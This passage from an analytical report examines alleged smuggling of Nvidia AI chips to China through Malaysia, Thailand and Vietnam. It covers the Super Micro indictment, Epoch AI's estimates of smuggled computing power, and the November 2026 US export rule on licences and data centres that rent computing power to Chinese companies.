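There are also smaller pieces of evidence. WireScreen found a Chinese company that offers restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers and says it sourced them from Malaysia. A reseller's advertising is weak evidence, since the reseller may not have the chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia intercepted a suspect shipment of AI servers worth that amount in October 2026.

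### Thailand

The largest criminal case is in the United States. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed the indictment in New York on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. It charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They allegedly sold servers to a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, knowing that the real buyers were in China.

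The U.S. Department of Justice says that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but it does not say that all of them reached China. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went there.

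The Justice Department's indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $34,000 per GPU, that would be some 15,000 GPUs. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, instead gives $150 million for April and May. The indictment's figure is preferable because FDD is summarising the prosecutors' allegations.

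Those weeks ended at about the time the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, so the defendants may have been trying to beat the deadline, as lawful buyers were. The business had grown quickly. Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, accounting for $99.7 million of its revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Super Micro's fiscal year ends in June, so nearly all of the $2.5 billion must have come after the middle of 2024.

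None of this has been proved. Fortune could not reach the three defendants for comment. When FDD wrote about the case in March 2026, Liaw and Sun were in custody awaiting trial and Chang was a fugitive. Fortune reported that the indictment does not charge Super Micro and that the company has said it is cooperating with law enforcement. In earlier statements quoted by FDD, Nvidia dismissed smuggling allegations in general as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

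The Thai connection comes from press reports rather than from prosecutors. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national AI effort and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several end customers. Neither company is a defendant in the indictment.

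If Bloomberg is right, the biggest alleged diversion went through Thailand, which got much less attention than Malaysia when the trade figures came out. But that diversion may explain little of the growth in Taiwan's exports. The Justice Department says that many of the servers were assembled in the United States. FDD says that the defendants routed servers through Taiwan, so some could appear in Taiwanese export records, but no published breakdown would show them. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Thailand rose by only about $1 billion in 2024, so they probably included few such servers before 2025.

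### Vietnam

The evidence for Vietnam consists of individual shipment records. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment, at $268,000, was worth less than the GPUs in one new eight-GPU server. The total is about 0.1% of the value of what Taiwan sent Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025, and Vietnam accounts for only part of it.

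AEOW/INPACT, a group that publishes investigations based on open records, found six shipments worth $642,060 through Vietnam and Malaysia. On the Vietnamese route, a company sent 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to a Hong Kong firm in July and October 2024. INPACT links both companies to the same electronics manufacturer in the Chinese city of Suzhou. By Epoch AI's conversion, 24 A100s have about the computing power of one server with eight H100s.

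These Vietnamese shipments would have needed a US licence to go on to Hong Kong. INPACT treats them as circumvention, but trade records do not show whether anyone held a licence, so the breach is an inference. The product descriptions in the records can also be unreliable. One of INPACT's Malaysian consignments was described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", which is not a real product, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards and the H100 is not one. It is therefore hard to be sure what was shipped.

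INPACT also traced the Vietnamese supply of A100s back through Taiwan to Nvidia's Singapore branch. This is the only direct link between Taiwan's exports and the Vietnamese cases, and it involves a few dozen chips at most.

C4ADS says its totals "almost certainly understate" the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. It would have missed records that list only a "server". The small totals therefore do not rule out larger flows through Vietnam, but they are not evidence of them, and there are no allegations about Vietnam comparable to those involving Megaspeed or Super Micro.

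C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases show that restricted chips reached China, but not which country they came through.

### How much reached China by all routes?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

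The figure combines two estimates, one of which starts from the chips leaving legitimate sellers. For that estimate, Epoch AI listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divided the result by the share of all diversion that it thinks journalists and prosecutors have uncovered.

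The detected share is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing by 25% multiplies the total by four. The report's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, which would multiply the total by anywhere from 1.25 to 10, but a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%. With either range, this assumption accounts for much of the width of the final interval.

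The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This estimate is even less certain than the first because the range for sales per dealer is so wide.

| Estimate of computing power smuggled through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
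| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | about 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers in China | about 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | about 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But several of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

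The agreement with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both estimates draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk built its estimate on that work, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its dealer model from it. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

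Epoch AI does not divide its estimate by country, but its list of allegations mostly involves Southeast Asia. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. Together with the two entries that match the Singapore case, they make up about 95% of the alleged total. Southeast Asia may be the main route, or investigators may have looked hardest there. Without Megaspeed, where the evidence of diversion is weakest, the alleged total would fall by almost 40%.

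By contrast, the entry for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal, that of a company called Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the total. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use remotely, since that hardware never enters China.

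## How did governments respond, and what changed in US export rules?

Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. The United States did not require licences for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand until November 2026. The trade surge may have influenced the first draft of the US rule, but the final version came days after a scandal involving Megaspeed and Nvidia. The rule also restricts what data centres can rent to Chinese companies. Vietnam is not on the new list of countries, most likely because an older licence requirement already covers it.

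### Malaysia's permits and seizures

By March 2025 Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments. The Singapore fraud case, in which prosecutors had filed charges in late February, is a more likely reason than Taiwan's export figures. Those figures drew little attention until April, so they probably didn't prompt the request.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. It relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods outside Malaysia's control list if the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on Malaysia, so the ministry was probably trying to show that it could police the trade itself.

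The permit rule did not limit what Taiwan could send to Malaysia or which customers a Malaysian data centre could serve. Smugglers are also unlikely to apply for permits, so enforcement depends on officials finding the goods.

They seized 72 servers at an airport in June 2026 and 30 more in October. The October servers were presumably the $12.2 million shipment that Fortune reported. That works out at about $407,000 each, close to the price of a standard server with eight recent Nvidia chips. If the June servers cost the same, the two seizures were worth about $41 million, or 0.6% of what kakashiii111 counted for January to April 2025. The seizures came more than a year after that surge, so they are weak evidence of how much left Malaysia at the time.

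Malaysia did more after the US announced its new rule on 16 November 2026. Two days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that customs and enforcement agencies would help review past shipments.

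On 24 November the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority then prepared to advise data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The US had listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was not a Malaysian company.

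### Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a server-export case involving routes through Japan and Indonesia. The case suggests that tighter checks in Malaysia alone could push smugglers elsewhere. It is not evidence about Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam, and Taiwan's export figures for those countries would not normally include servers sent through Japan or Indonesia.

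Taiwan's government plans prison terms for people who export servers illegally, and Nvidia has been reviewing shipments in Taiwan. Both steps came too late to affect exports in 2024 and early 2025.

Little is on record about what the Thai and Vietnamese governments did, though the United States has blacklisted Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary.

### Sixteen months without a US rule

The draft rule that Bloomberg reported on 4 July 2025 would have formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Companies based in the US and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to both places without a licence for the first few months. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule of this kind until November 2026.

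Meanwhile, the US moved towards tightening some controls and loosened others. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Three days later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips but better than the H20. It would have been odd to tighten controls on Malaysia over chips reaching China while approving more direct sales to China, though nobody has shown that this caused the delay.

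### Licences for five countries

A new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, but the business that ships them must report to BIS. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. A Taiwanese firm could send servers to Microsoft in Johor without a licence, but would need one to send the same servers to a Malaysian company.

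| Shipment | Early 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To Malaysia or Thailand, for an American company | No licence | No licence, but reports to BIS |
| To Malaysia or Thailand, for a local company | No licence | Licence |
| To Vietnam, for a local company | Licence | Licence (inferred) |
| To Malaysia or Thailand, for a Chinese-owned company | Licence | Licence |
| To a non-Chinese data centre in Malaysia that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Generally no licence | Licence |

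Server factories may be less affected than data centres owned by local companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced computing hardware. That exception could let Taiwanese firms keep sending boards to Johor for assembly, depending on its conditions.

The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including, according to Morrison Foerster, its controls on AI model weights.

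### Why Vietnam is not among the five

BIS does not mention Vietnam in the rule's summary, but the rule restores the older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. If Vietnam was still in Group D:1 in November 2026, the restored requirement covers it, so BIS did not need to add it to the new list.

The licence requirement may have lapsed in practice for a time. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older country list with a worldwide requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear which licence requirements still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that exporters still needed licences for companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, but described a policy of not enforcing the other destination-based requirements for these chips. Read literally, that policy would have let a Vietnamese-owned buyer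 receive the chips without a licence, so some shipments to Vietnam after May 2025 may have arrived without one, even though the country was in Group D:1.

Vietnam may now face stricter rules than Malaysia. In the rule's summary, the exclusion for American companies appears only in connection with the five listed countries. Unless another exception applies, an American cloud company would need a licence to install advanced chips in Vietnam but not in Malaysia.

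### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule also covers hardware that never goes to China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. The restriction depends on where the data centre's customers have their headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres *in* arms-embargoed countries.

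BIS said in an advisory opinion in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control mostly works around that position by regulating the hardware according to its use, rather than by calling the rental an export. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after its chips arrive, BIS also requires a licence for that change of use.

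The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s (95 servers with eight each), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

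This threshold is low by industry standards. At $34,000 each, 760 GPUs would cost about $26 million, and they would need a little over 1 MW of power. If the roughly 300 servers that the Chinese developer rented in Malaysia held H100s, that rental alone involved more than three times the threshold number of GPUs.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. BIS adds together the chips at sites that are networked to work as one, so the company's sites could not be networked that way. Unconnected sites would be much less useful for training one large model, but they could still run finished models.

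Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media and shopping sites. Companies like TikTok's owner may therefore be able to keep part of their Malaysian computing, though not their general AI training.

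### What moved Washington?

BIS said it chose the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule's summary does not cite Taiwan's exports or set out the evidence against each country. It explains the rule's wider purpose by describing how AI models might help an adversary's military and intelligence services, for example to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

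The timing suggests that the trade figures played some role. US officials were already worried about Malaysia in March 2025, but the July draft came two months after the coverage of April's record exports and named Malaysia, where the surge was largest. It also named Thailand, for which nobody had published a comparable series, so officials must have had other grounds as well, perhaps intelligence about the company that prosecutors later called Company-1.

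The figures may have contributed to the draft rule, but they did not get it issued. The Super Micro indictment apparently didn't either, since prosecutors filed it in March 2026 and the rule came out eight months later. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

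The rule's unusual authorship also suggests political pressure from outside the Commerce Department. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The list of countries fits the criminal and press investigations better than it fits the trade surge. Megaspeed is Singaporean and had an Indonesian subsidiary, and Company-1 is reportedly Thai. Neither explains Brazil's inclusion. Diplomacy may also explain the timing, because the rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi, and Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings.

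I'd guess that the trade figures helped put Malaysia on the agenda in 2025, but that the later cases and the Megaspeed scandal influenced the BIS rule much more.

### The case for the rule, and the objections

The strongest argument for the rule is that it tackles both remote access, which the old controls left mostly lawful, and diversion, which they left hard to spot. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

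A licence requirement lets officials ask, before the servers leave the factory, why a small company wants $2.5 billion of them. It won't stop every fraud, because a buyer willing to mislead suppliers, as the defendants in the Singapore case allegedly did, could also lie on a licence application. BIS also requires exporters and data centres to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, and says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

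Much of the objection from industry is about uncertainty. BIS made the changes without first consulting the public and is taking comments only until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says some of the changes were unexpected, and identifies the threshold and the method for combining sites as issues for companies to raise. The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". BIS's statements in 2009 and 2014 gave data centre operators good reason to think those rentals were allowed.

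Malaysia's government also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules for serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for more guidance and support for companies.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a firmer line on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted a condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the US, but rejected any limit on Chinese companies investing there and making chips for their own markets. This condition differs from the main requirements of the November rule, which concern chips entering Malaysia and the customers of its data centres. Anwar may have been describing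 separate trade negotiations, so the speech does not show that Malaysia has accepted the whole rule.

Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had not fled the market but had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding.

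An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the capacity that operators in Southeast Asia had signed up for "may not happen". This was one person's guess, made within days of the rule, but a lot of capacity was still unbuilt and could be cancelled. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres would need up to 23,500 MW, but only 55 were operating in November. Johor had 1,110 MW in operation in the first half of the year.
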